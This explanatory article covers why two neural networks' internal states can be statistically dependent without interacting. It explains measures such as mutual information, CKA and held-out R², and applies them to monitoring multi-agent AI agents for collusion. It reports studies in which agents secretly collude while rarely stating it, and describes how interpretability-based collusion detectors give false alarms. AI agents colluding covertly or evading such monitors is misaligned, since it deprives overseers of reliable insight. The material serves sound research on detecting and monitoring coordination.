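# Why two models' internal states can be statistically dependent without interacting, and how to tell

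## What does it mean for two models' internal states to depend on each other?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces at a given moment are the network's internal state (or hidden state) at that layer. Two networks have dependent internal states when knowing the state of one changes the probabilities of the states of the other. In 2026, several research groups recorded the internal states of AI agents, which are models that act on instructions and often work in groups, and looked for dependence between them as a sign of coordination. Interaction can produce dependence, but so can a shared prompt or shared training, even between models that have never communicated. Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier, when they began recording the brains of two people at once.

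### Internal states

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, where each function is a layer applied to the previous layer's output. For each input, a layer with $D$ neurons produces $D$ numbers, called its activation vector. Stacking these vectors for $N$ inputs gives a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. The measures of dependence described below compare two such tables, one from each model, row by row.

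A language model's input text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds one vector per token. A researcher therefore has to choose both a layer and a token. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of models in conversation and used the vector at the last token of each prompt, because that vector draws on all the earlier tokens.

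Training adjusts a network's weights, the numerical parameters inside its layers. Once the weights stop changing, the model is frozen, and its state is a function of what it reads. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, write this state for a language-model agent as $h = \phi_W(\text{context}, X)$, where $W$ is the weights and $X$ is the text the agent has written. Software usually picks each new word at random according to the model's probabilities, so chance can enter the state through $X$.

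*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) treats a language model as a map from prompts to hidden states and argues that different prompts lead to different states, which means that a frozen model's state identifies its prompt. Anything two agents' prompts share is therefore reflected in both states before either agent writes anything.

### Choosing the samples

Dependence between two models' internal states is defined by probabilities over a set of cases in which the states vary, so a single pair of states is neither dependent nor independent. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) allow each case, or sample, to be a time point, a summary of a whole episode or a single prompt. A sample can also be a conversation or a training run, and the choice affects what a high dependence score can mean.

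Suppose two frozen models, A and B, each have a neuron that is 1 on French text and 0 on English text. A researcher gives both models the same thousand texts, half of them French. The two neurons always agree, so either one's value can be inferred from the other's. This is the largest dependence two such neurons can have, and it arises because both models distinguish French from English. If the researcher instead draws a separate text for each model, the dependence vanishes, although the models have not changed. It also vanishes if every text is in English, because then neither neuron varies.

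Now suppose the samples are successive turns of one conversation between A and B, which starts in English and changes to French halfway through. The neurons again match, but now the reason may be that A switched language and B followed, or that a user told both to switch. If each sample is instead a whole conversation, with one value per model, the score depends on how conversations differ from one another, for example in their topics or instructions.

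The result is different again when the comparison is across training runs. Suppose the researcher fixes a single French sentence and repeatedly trains both models from new random weights, and that in each run chance decides, separately in each model, whether the neuron's activation goes up or down on French. Across runs the two neurons are then independent, no matter how well both models handle French. Dependence would suggest that something that varied between runs affected both models, such as the selection of training texts, or that one model learned from the other.

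### Measuring dependence

Correlation, the oldest of the common measures, describes how closely pairs of single values, such as the activations of one neuron from each model, follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can completely fail to detect other kinds of relationships. For example, if one neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other's value is always the square of the first's, their correlation is zero even though the first neuron determines the second.

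Mutual information covers relations of any shape. For two states $A$ and $B$ it is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. (For continuous states an integral replaces the sum.) Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. The value is zero only when the two states are independent. In the example with a thousand shared texts, each of the two possible outcomes has probability ½ where independence would give it ¼, and the formula yields 1 bit. For the neuron and its square it yields about 0.92 bits.

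Mutual information does not describe the form of the relation between two states. Any reversible recoding of either state leaves it unchanged, so a simple correspondence and a scrambled one can have the same mutual information. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that in a frozen network with no internal noise and smooth, strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between a discrete input and a hidden layer equals the entropy of the input for almost any weights. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats, whether or not the network has learned anything. With continuous inputs, it is infinite. Published estimates are often lower because researchers first sort the activations into bins, and the width of the bins affects the result.

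Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares which inputs two models treat as similar. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers across networks. For each model separately, one computes how similar its state on every input is to its state on every other input. The result is a square table of similarities per model, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. In its linear version, with $X$ and $Y$ as the two activation tables after subtracting each column's mean,

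$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating one model's activations or multiplying them all by a constant makes no difference to it, and the two models can have different numbers of neurons. The numerator comes from a test of statistical independence, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that it does not estimate mutual information, so a CKA of 0.8 does not correspond to any number of bits.

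CKA also normally involves a common input, since measures of this family, as Klabunde and colleagues define them, compare two models' states on the same inputs. They measure how similarly two networks organise those inputs, and networks can organise them alike without any contact. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match corresponding layers in networks that had started training from different random weights.

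The last measure, held-out $R^2$, asks how well a researcher can predict one model's state from the other's. The researcher fits a map, usually linear, on some of the samples and then tests it on the rest:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert b_i - \hat b_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert b_i - \bar b \rVert^2}.$$

Here $b_i$ is B's actual state in test sample $i$, $\hat b_i$ is the prediction from A's state and $\bar b$ is B's average state. A perfect prediction gives 1, and a negative value means the map did worse than always guessing the average. Testing on fresh samples is essential because hidden states can contain thousands of numbers, and a linear map with as many inputs as there are samples can fit those samples perfectly by accident. For each model pair, Zhang and colleagues fitted their maps on 80% of 6,500 pairs of states, with conversational turns as samples, and kept each conversation on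 one side of the split. Turns from the same conversation share characters and history, so splitting them up could have inflated the score.

A linear $R^2$ misses relations that no linear map can capture. It also depends on which model is predicted from which, but this asymmetry does not show the direction of influence. Suppose A's state holds two unrelated signals of equal variance and B's state holds only one of them. Predicting B from A gives an $R^2$ of 1 and predicting A from B gives 0.5, even if both models took their signals from the same document and neither influenced the other. Correlation, mutual information and CKA are symmetric, so swapping the models does not change them. None of the four measures shows causation. Berg and colleagues make this point about mutual information between hidden states, noting that a large value can reflect direct interaction, indirect coupling, common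 input, shared labels or any mixture of them.

### Interaction and its alternatives

Two systems interact directly if changing one's state or messages changes the other's state through a channel between them, with everything else held fixed. To test whether A affects B, one would change only the message A sends, keep B's weights, instructions and random draws fixed, and check whether B's state changes. But if different prompts give a language model different states, almost any edit to a message in B's prompt will change B's state slightly. The test therefore needs to measure how much the state changes, and whether irrelevant text in the same place would change it as much.

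*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) compared communicating and isolated agents built on GPT-4o, using their outputs rather than their hidden states. Five agents repeatedly assigned probabilities to five categories. Liu measured how much each agent's answer shifted between rounds and divided this by the shift in isolated agents. When the agents received the average of their peers' answers, the ratio was 0.803, meaning that they shifted about a fifth less than isolated agents. The ratio was 0.978 without messages and 1.082 when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the peers' answers, so the content of the messages evidently mattered. But the messages also repeated the agent's own previous answer, which could steady the agent without any influence from its peers. Liu therefore treats the reduction as an upper limit on social influence.

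One model can also influence another through a third system or a shared environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes pricing agents that adapt to each other's observed prices without communicating. It also describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The agents do influence each other, but indirectly through posted prices, and holding those prices fixed would stop the influence.

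*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a simulation in which the channel between agents is adjustable. Each of 17 agents on a circle read a description of where the others were, then chose to advance, stay or move back. The agents sent no messages. A number $K$ determined how far each action moved an agent. With GPT-5.4 mini, numerical descriptions and $K = 0.08$, all six runs ended in near-perfect alignment. At $K = 0$, the agents still chose actions, but the actions didn't move them, so no agent could affect another. Their states could still have been dependent, because they all read about the same set of positions.

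A model can also build up information about a partner by interacting with it through an environment. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) examines agents whose hidden state carries over from one step to the next. It reports that simple classifiers could extract no information about a partner's speed from the hidden state at the start of an episode. Later states held information about partners' abilities, but significantly less when the agent could not directly influence its partner's behaviour.

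The alternatives to interaction need no path from one system to the other:

- Common input is a signal that reaches both systems and varies across the samples, such as the day's news sent to two agents each morning. An instruction that never changes does not count, because a constant cannot make two states vary together.
- Shared labels are training targets that two systems have in common, so that they learn to respond alike. Two image classifiers that learn from one set of labelled photographs are an example.
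- Co-stimulation means prompting or stimulating two systems in parallel, so that their responses vary together without passing between them. An operator might send a hard legal question to one model and a hard medical question to another, then easy questions to both.

All of these are common causes, the general term for factors that affect both systems and so make their states dependent.

### False alarms and missed coupling

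If an operator sends the same news to a hundred copies of one model, the internal states of practically every pair will be dependent. A monitor that treats dependence as coordination would flag them all. Mohsin and Rahman document a closely related error. In their simulated committees, some agents received a secret instruction to collude, while others received the same instruction with a note that they had declined it. The researchers rebuilt a published detector that flags agents whose internal states drift away from those of normal agents, and it flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. This detector measures distance from a norm rather than dependence between a pair, but the same mistake is possible with both. The flagged agents shared mostly something they had read, and an operator would have mistaken that for a joint decision.

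Dismissing all dependence as a by-product of shared prompts could mean missing real coordination, since the transcript may contain no other sign of it. In one environment that Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. In the committees that Mohsin and Rahman studied, 57% of attempts at collusion reached the vote without any colluder publicly arguing for the option they were secretly promoting.

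## Why can models that never interact have dependent states?

Models that never interact can have dependent states because some other factor affects both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this idea its standard form in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to his common cause principle, if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both.

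### Screening off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%.

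The excess disappears when we look separately at nights with tainted food and nights without it. Both actors are ill on 64% of the tainted nights, which is just 0.8 × 0.8, and on 1% of the others, which is 0.1 × 0.1. Reichenbach's term for this is screening off. With the common cause fixed, knowing that one actor is ill tells us nothing more about the other. For two models' states $H_A$ and $H_B$ and a common cause $X$, the condition is

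$$p(h_A, h_B \mid x) = p(h_A \mid x)\,p(h_B \mid x) \quad \text{for every value } x.$$

The principle explains a pattern over many nights, not what happened on any one night. On about 88% of the nights when both actors are ill, the food was tainted, and on the rest they fell ill together by coincidence.

In *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models*, Allen, Barrett and colleagues (2016) explain why a classical common cause should screen off its effects from each other. They assume that each effect is a fixed function of the common cause and some further factors, so that $H_A = f_A(X, \lambda_A)$ and $H_B = f_B(X, \lambda_B)$. If $X$ includes everything that affects both, then $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are causally unconnected and therefore independent. With $X$ fixed, only $\lambda_A$ can change $H_A$ and only $\lambda_B$ can change $H_B$, so the two states are independent as well.

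Frozen language models fit this description closely. The weights determine the function, $X$ is the shared prompt, and $\lambda$ is the random draws used to select each word. If both models use the same random seed, the seed affects both, so it belongs in $X$.

Fixing only part of a common cause usually does not remove the dependence it creates. In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) analyse two agents that view one object from different angles and cannot see each other's internal states. Because the object varies from case to case, the agents' states are dependent before they communicate. If each agent viewed an unrelated object, the joint probability of their states would be the product of the separate probabilities. Taniguchi and colleagues then sort the objects into categories and show that some dependence can remain within a category. Two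 agents looking at the same apple may both register that it is unusually red, so their states can be dependent even if every object is an apple. Similarly, fixing a prompt's topic does not remove the dependence between states that also reflect its wording.

Screening off does not prove that the fixed variable was a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that $X$ also screens off $H_A$ from $H_B$ if A affects $X$ and $X$ affects B. Suppose A writes a message and B reads only that message. The two states are independent once the message is fixed, even though A influenced B through it. A researcher who holds an entire transcript fixed may therefore remove the dependence caused by the interaction along with the dependence caused by the common input.

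### The same dependence with and without interaction

A simple linear example shows how little the two states reveal on their own. Two models receive a common input $X$ with variance 1, and each model's state is a single number, equal to the input plus private noise with variance 0.25:

$$H_A = X + e_A, \qquad H_B = X + e_B.$$

All three ingredients are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. Both states have variance 1.25, and their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 1, so their correlation $\rho$ is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The mutual information between two jointly normal variables is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, which here is 0.74 bits. All of this information comes from $X$, and neither model affects the other.

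Now suppose there is no common input and A influences B. Let $H_A$ have variance 1.25, and let

$$H_B = 0.8\,H_A + e,$$

where the noise $e$ has variance 0.45. The variance of $H_B$ is 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25, and its covariance with $H_A$ is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. These are the same values as before. Since means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, the joint distribution of $H_A$ and $H_B$ is also the same. Correlation, mutual information, CKA and held-out $R^2$ cannot tell the two cases apart, and neither can any other statistic computed from the two states alone, however much data the researcher collects.

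A mixture of the two explanations fits equally well. Let $H_A = X + e_A$ as in the common-input case, and let $H_B = 0.5X + 0.4H_A + e$, with noise of variance 0.4. The input's own effect on B contributes half of the covariance and A's influence on B contributes the other half. The three cases differ only once the researcher measures $X$ or changes A's state:

| | Common input only | Common input and influence | Influence only |
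|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the states | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with $X$ fixed | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 ($X$ affects neither state) |
| Change in $H_B$ when a researcher raises $H_A$ by 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The problem extends beyond normal distributions. As Allen and colleagues note, a function of one variable and some unobserved noise can reproduce any conditional probabilities for another. So whatever the joint distribution of two states, a process in which A influences B could have generated it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes mathematical results showing that a hidden common cause can also, in principle, account for any correlation. For example, an unseen source might have fixed both states in advance.

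A zero correlation can be misleading too. If $H_A = X + e_A$ and $H_B = 0.8H_A - X + e$, the influence of A and the effect of the input can cancel exactly, leaving the two states independent even though A affects B. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that such cancellations do not occur, because they require a precise balance between unrelated quantities. This assumption is reasonable for most natural systems, but the data on the two states cannot confirm it.

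### How much dependence inputs can produce

Without a channel between two models, the information their inputs share limits how dependent their states can be. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the inputs. Assume that the weights are fixed, and that each model's internal noise is independent of the other model's noise and of both inputs. Then

$$I(H_A; H_B) \le I(X_A; X_B).$$

The proof uses the data processing inequality, which Steudel and Ay (2010), in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors*, state for any three variables $U$, $V$ and $W$. If $U$ and $W$ are independent with $V$ fixed, then $I(U;W) \le I(U;V)$. To see why, write the information that $V$ and $W$ together give about $U$ in two ways:

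$$I(U;V) + I(U;W \mid V) = I(U;W) + I(U;V \mid W).$$

The second term on the left is zero by assumption, and the last term on the right cannot be negative.

Applying the inequality twice gives the bound. With $X_B$ fixed, only B's private noise can change $H_B$, so $H_B$ is independent of $X_A$, and $I(X_A;H_B) \le I(X_A;X_B)$. With $X_A$ fixed, only A's private noise can change $H_A$, so $H_A$ is independent of $H_B$, and $I(H_A;H_B) \le I(X_A;H_B)$. The two states therefore share no more information than the two inputs do.

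Suppose a coin toss decides whether both models read French or English, and each model then receives its own randomly chosen text in that language. The two texts share exactly 1 bit of information, so the models' complete states can share at most 1 bit, even if each contains thousands of numbers. One neuron in each model that distinguishes French from English is enough to reach this limit. If both models instead read the same text, chosen from a thousand equally likely ones, the limit rises to about 10 bits. In the linear example, both models receive exactly the same continuous number, so the limit is infinite, and only the private noise keeps the mutual information down to 0.74 bits.

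Private inputs share no information, so the states must have a mutual information of exactly zero. This is true even of two identical copies of one model. The copies would respond in the same way to the same text, but knowing how one responded to its own text does not help anyone guess which text the other received. Berg and colleagues saw this in agents that they had trained separately to give the same answers. With private inputs, average dependence within the groups their method picked out was only 1.01 times the dependence between groups, whereas a shared input made clear groups appear. (Estimates from finite samples can still come out above zero when the true value is zero.)

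The bound assumes fixed weights. If the samples are training runs, the weights also vary, so anything that shapes both models' weights, such as shared training examples, counts as part of the inputs.

If the true mutual information between two states exceeds the limit, at least one assumption must be false. The models may have a channel between them or an overlooked common cause, such as a shared random seed. A value below the limit does not rule out a channel, because the models may interact only weakly.

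With three or more models, the amount of dependence can also show how many of them a single cause must affect. For example, suppose three neurons, one in each of three models, are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree. Three separate sources that each reach only two of the models cannot produce this agreement. Steudel and Ay prove that if no single source reaches all three neurons, their joint entropy must be at least half the sum of their individual entropies, or 1.5 bits. Neurons that always agree have a joint entropy of only 1 bit, so a single source must reach all three. That source could be a shared prompt. It could also be one of the models influencing the other two, because Steudel and Ay count a variable as one of its own sources.

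### Four kinds of synchrony

Neuroscientists have their own classification of these cases, which they developed for hyperscanning, the simultaneous recording of two or more people's brains. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, bases it on pendulum clocks. In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens reported that the pendulums of two clocks on the same support came to swing exactly opposite to each other, however they had started. Each pendulum slightly moved the support, which nudged the other pendulum until the nudges balanced. Burgess distinguishes four ways in which two clocks might keep time together, and each has a counterpart in AI models:

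- In reciprocal synchrony, each clock affects the other. Two agents that answer each other's messages are in this position.
- In driven synchrony, one clock affects the other but not the reverse. This happens when one agent reads another's output and never replies.
- In induced synchrony, an outside force moves both clocks. Common input and co-stimulation affect models in this way.
- In coincidental synchrony, the clocks have no connection, but their pendulums swing at the same rate and so stay in step. Two agents on unrelated jobs might repeat the same cycle of planning, using a tool and checking the result, at the same speed.

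Whether two pendulum clocks that swing in sync by coincidence count as dependent is determined by how the samples are drawn. If all the samples come from a single run, one pendulum's position predicts the other's. If each sample comes from a new run in which each clock starts at its own random point in its swing, one pendulum's position doesn't help predict the other's.

Some widely used measures cannot distinguish coincidental synchrony from the other kinds. Burgess simulated pairs of brain rhythms with unrelated random fluctuations and calculated their phase-locking value. This measure scores how constant the timing difference between two rhythms is, from 0 to 1. For rhythms about as regular as those in human recordings, the score was 0.58 even though the coupling was zero. If two rhythms are regular, the timing difference between them varies little, whether or not they are connected. Burgess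 found the same problem in recordings of people who had never met during the experiment.

Burgess therefore proposed testing whether one rhythm's departures from its regular cycle give information about the other's. One measure of this, the circular correlation coefficient, showed almost no bias in the simulations with zero coupling. For two agents running the same cycle, we can check whether a delay in one goes with a delay in the other. If it does, coincidence is less likely, but the agents may still not be interacting, because a slow server could delay both.

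Dumas and Fairhurst (2021), in *Reciprocity and alignment*, use "spurious coupling" for dependence that arises without any exchange of information, from shared input, shared noise or a common property of the two systems. The coupling is spurious, but the dependence can be real. The correlation of 0.8 in the linear example is real, and a stricter significance test would not remove it.

Real encounters often combine several kinds of synchrony. Dumas and Fairhurst describe a salsa couple who both follow the music and adapt to each other. Two agents in conversation usually share a topic and some instructions, and they also respond to each other's messages.

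### Limits of the principle

To make two states conditionally independent, a researcher has to fix every common cause, including those nobody has thought to measure. Suppose the input $X$ in the linear example is the sum of two independent parts, each with variance 0.5, one reflecting a prompt's topic and the other its language. Fixing the topic lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.67. A researcher unaware that the language also varied might attribute the remaining correlation to interaction. Controlling for an imperfect measurement of a common cause also leaves some dependence.

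In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001), the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that quantities that change steadily over time are a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with high values of one tend to have high values of the other, although neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution. The correlation in the sample therefore does not show that the underlying probabilities are dependent. But the entry also notes that this reply might exclude Reichenbach's own example of the theatre troupe, because illnesses last more than a day and so successive days are not independent either.

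Whichever side is right, hidden states can correlate over time just because both follow a trend. Two agents in separate conversations might each have a neuron whose activation rises by 0.1 per turn as the text grows longer, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 20 turns, the expected correlation between the neurons is about 0.8, as high as in the linear example. The correlation disappears if the researcher instead compares many pairs of conversations at the same turn.

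Quantities that drift slowly can appear correlated when they are unrelated, even if they have no steady trend. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, standard tests classified too many neurons whose activity wandered randomly from trial to trial as tracking the value of an action, because the tests treated neighbouring trials as independent. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that slow movement of recording probes in the brain can also make unrelated signals appear significantly correlated. A long conversation may likewise contain far fewer independent samples than turns.

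Finally, dependence can arise from how a researcher selects samples. When two independent variables both affect an outcome, they generally become dependent among cases with the same outcome. Suppose two agents work on unrelated tasks with private inputs, and each succeeds half the time and has a neuron that is 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The neurons are independent over all episodes. If the researcher keeps only episodes in which at least one agent succeeded, three equally likely combinations remain, and the neurons have a correlation of −0.5 and a mutual information of 0.25 bits. If the researcher keeps only episodes in which both agents had the same result, the neurons always match and their mutual information is 1 bit. A study of collusion that examined only episodes in which the agents made the same choice could therefore create dependence between agents that had no contact and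 no common input.

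## How much dependence comes from the same inputs and prompts?

Two networks that receive the same inputs can get almost the highest possible similarity score even if their weights are random. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. They made two scrambled copies of a trained network by adding different random noise to every weight, and gave both copies the same 20 photographs. At the first layer, the copies had a similarity score (CKA) of 0.99. The trained network and a fine-tuned version of it, which was trained further on new photographs, had a CKA of only 0.95, even though they should have had far more in common than the scrambled copies.

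### Why random networks look alike

Random weights roughly preserve the similarities between inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels produce similar activations at the first layer, whatever the weights are. Both of the similarity tables that CKA compares therefore resemble the table of similarities between the photographs themselves.

A simple case shows how large this effect can be. Let two networks each have one linear layer of $D$ neurons, with weights drawn independently at random. If there are many inputs and they vary equally in $d$ independent directions, then

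$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{D}{D + d + 1}.$$

With 1,000 neurons, the score is about 0.50 for inputs that vary in 1,000 directions, 0.91 for 100 directions and 0.99 for 10. Photographs are closer to the 10-direction end, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and much of the variation lies in a few directions, such as overall brightness.

Small samples can also inflate CKA. If every neuron in both models is independent noise, the expected score for $D$ neurons and $n$ samples is about $D/(D+n)$, which is 0.98 for 1,000 neurons and 20 samples. With so many neurons, each state resembles only itself, so both tables have the same pattern. Neurons in a real first layer are correlated, which reduces the inflation, but some of the 0.99 may still come from using only 20 photographs. Debiased versions of CKA correct for sample size, but the effect of the common input remains however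 many photographs the researcher uses.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Cui and colleagues' correction, deconfounded CKA or dCKA, subtracts the part of each network's table that the inputs can explain:

1. Build a table $K^0$ of the similarities between the raw inputs, using the same formula as for the networks' states.
2. For each network's table $K$, find the multiple of $K^0$ that fits it best over all pairs of inputs, and subtract it:

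$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}, \qquad dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0.$$

3. Repair the result. Subtraction can leave a table that no set of states could produce, which shows up as negative eigenvalues. The method sets these to zero and rescales the rest.
4. Compute CKA between the two repaired tables.

After this correction, the scrambled copies scored 0.43 and the trained and fine-tuned networks scored 0.72, so the more closely related pair now scored higher.

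In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether each measure could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared it with 50 ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A pair counted as detected if its score was above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. The researchers made the random networks either by adding noise to the weights or by shuffling them. They repeated the test at eight successive blocks of layers:

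| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffling | dCKA, noise | dCKA, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helped in the third and fourth blocks, but neither measure worked well in the deeper ones. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks learned different high-level features because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different kinds of objects.

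The correction also changed the results for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences. They expected copies fine-tuned on languages more similar to English to stay closer to the original model. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with dCKA, although four languages are a small sample.

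A linear correction based on raw inputs leaves much of the effect of common input. Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds can have very different pixels, yet two trained networks may both represent them as similar. dCKA keeps this agreement, which is right for studying what networks have learned, but the agreement is still an effect of common input and not evidence of interaction. The trained and fine-tuned networks exchanged no signals while processing the photographs, so their score of 0.72 reflects the photographs and the networks' shared history.

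The inputs' effect may also be nonlinear. Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of the input similarity hardly improved the fit, though it helped slightly in deep layers. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the table for the raw inputs. This raised detection from 4% to 78% in the fifth block when the random networks had shuffled weights, but lowered it from 100% to 42% in the fourth block when the random networks had added noise. It also discards any genuine similarity that arose in earlier layers.

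### When the inputs make similar networks look different

The structure of the inputs can also lower a similarity score. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the four preferred directions are evenly spaced. If all four rotate by the same angle, a suitable linear readout still recovers the encoded direction perfectly, but the similarity between the states for two directions at right angles can change from 0 to as much as 0.5.

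Suppose a researcher tests two such networks on north, east, south and west. One network's neurons prefer exactly these directions, and the other's prefer directions rotated by 45 degrees. Linear CKA between the networks is then 0.82. Each network's state still identifies the direction, so the mutual information between the two states is 2 bits, the maximum for four equally likely inputs.

Similarity scores can also mislead when networks perform more complex computations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even can look less similar to each other than either does to a network that computes only simple linear features. A similarity score can therefore overstate or understate how much two states depend on a common input.

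### Features that occur together

Two networks can look alike because the features they use appear in the same inputs. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, imagines a neuron in one network that responds to cat ears and a neuron in another that responds to cat tails. Suppose half of the test images show cats, and a cat's ears and tail are each visible in 90% of those, independently of each other. If no other image contains either feature, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.82 and a mutual information of 0.56 bits. Among the cat images alone, both values are zero.

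Removing the similarity of the raw pixels would not reliably solve this, because the ears and the tail are different parts of the image. Jones describes a method called image inversion, which changes the test images instead. The researcher starts with an image from another category, such as a toucan, and gradually adjusts its pixels until the network's state is close to the state produced by a chosen cat image. If the network uses only tails to recognise cats, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, which activates the tail neuron but not the ear neuron.

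Across nine kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images. Jones found much lower similarity when the images contained only the features that one network in each pair used.

More recent work shows that such results also depend on the dataset. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) studied networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Earlier results suggested that this training leads different networks to similar internal states. With ordinary ImageNet photographs, similarity increased with resistance to such changes. For networks trained and tested on CIFAR-10, or on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, three of the four similarity measures showed no significant relationship. With inverted images, the relationship appeared in all three datasets. The four measures usually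 agreed within a dataset, so the choice of measure cannot explain why the results differed between datasets.

In an extreme case, a single pixel can make very different networks look alike. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on photographs with an added pixel whose position revealed the category. The second network classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and at close to chance without it, so it was evidently ignoring the rest of the image. The researchers compared the networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates one network's table of distances between its states with the other's.

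The score depended on the pixels' positions. If categories that the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together, the score was about as high as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower if the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's states, or if the test photographs had no added pixels.

Dujmović and colleagues chose these positions to produce a high score, but high scores can also arise without such tuning. In another experiment, they arranged the pixels by type of object, with those for animate objects in one area and those for inanimate objects in another. A network that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Real features often follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other more in shape, colour and texture than either resembles an aeroplane.

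The problem is sometimes less severe. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested networks on images in which shape and texture were correlated. Similarity analysis remained most sensitive to the feature the networks had learned to classify, even when the other feature was fairly strongly correlated with it.

Language models that read the same text can have this problem too. Suppose two agents process the same emails, and one has a neuron that tracks deadlines while the other has a neuron that tracks an angry tone. If urgent emails tend to be angry, the two neurons' activations will be dependent. Dujmović and colleagues point out that statistical adjustment may fail in such cases because the researcher does not know which features to adjust for.

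### Common signals in recurrent systems

In a recurrent network, the state depends on the previous state as well as the current input: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input at time $t$. Two copies of such a network may start in different states and then converge because they receive the same inputs. The simplest example is

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + u_t.$$

The inputs cancel when we subtract one copy's state from the other's, so each step multiplies the gap between the states by $a$. If $a = 0.9$, only about 0.5% of the initial gap remains after 50 steps. If $a = 1.1$, the gap grows.

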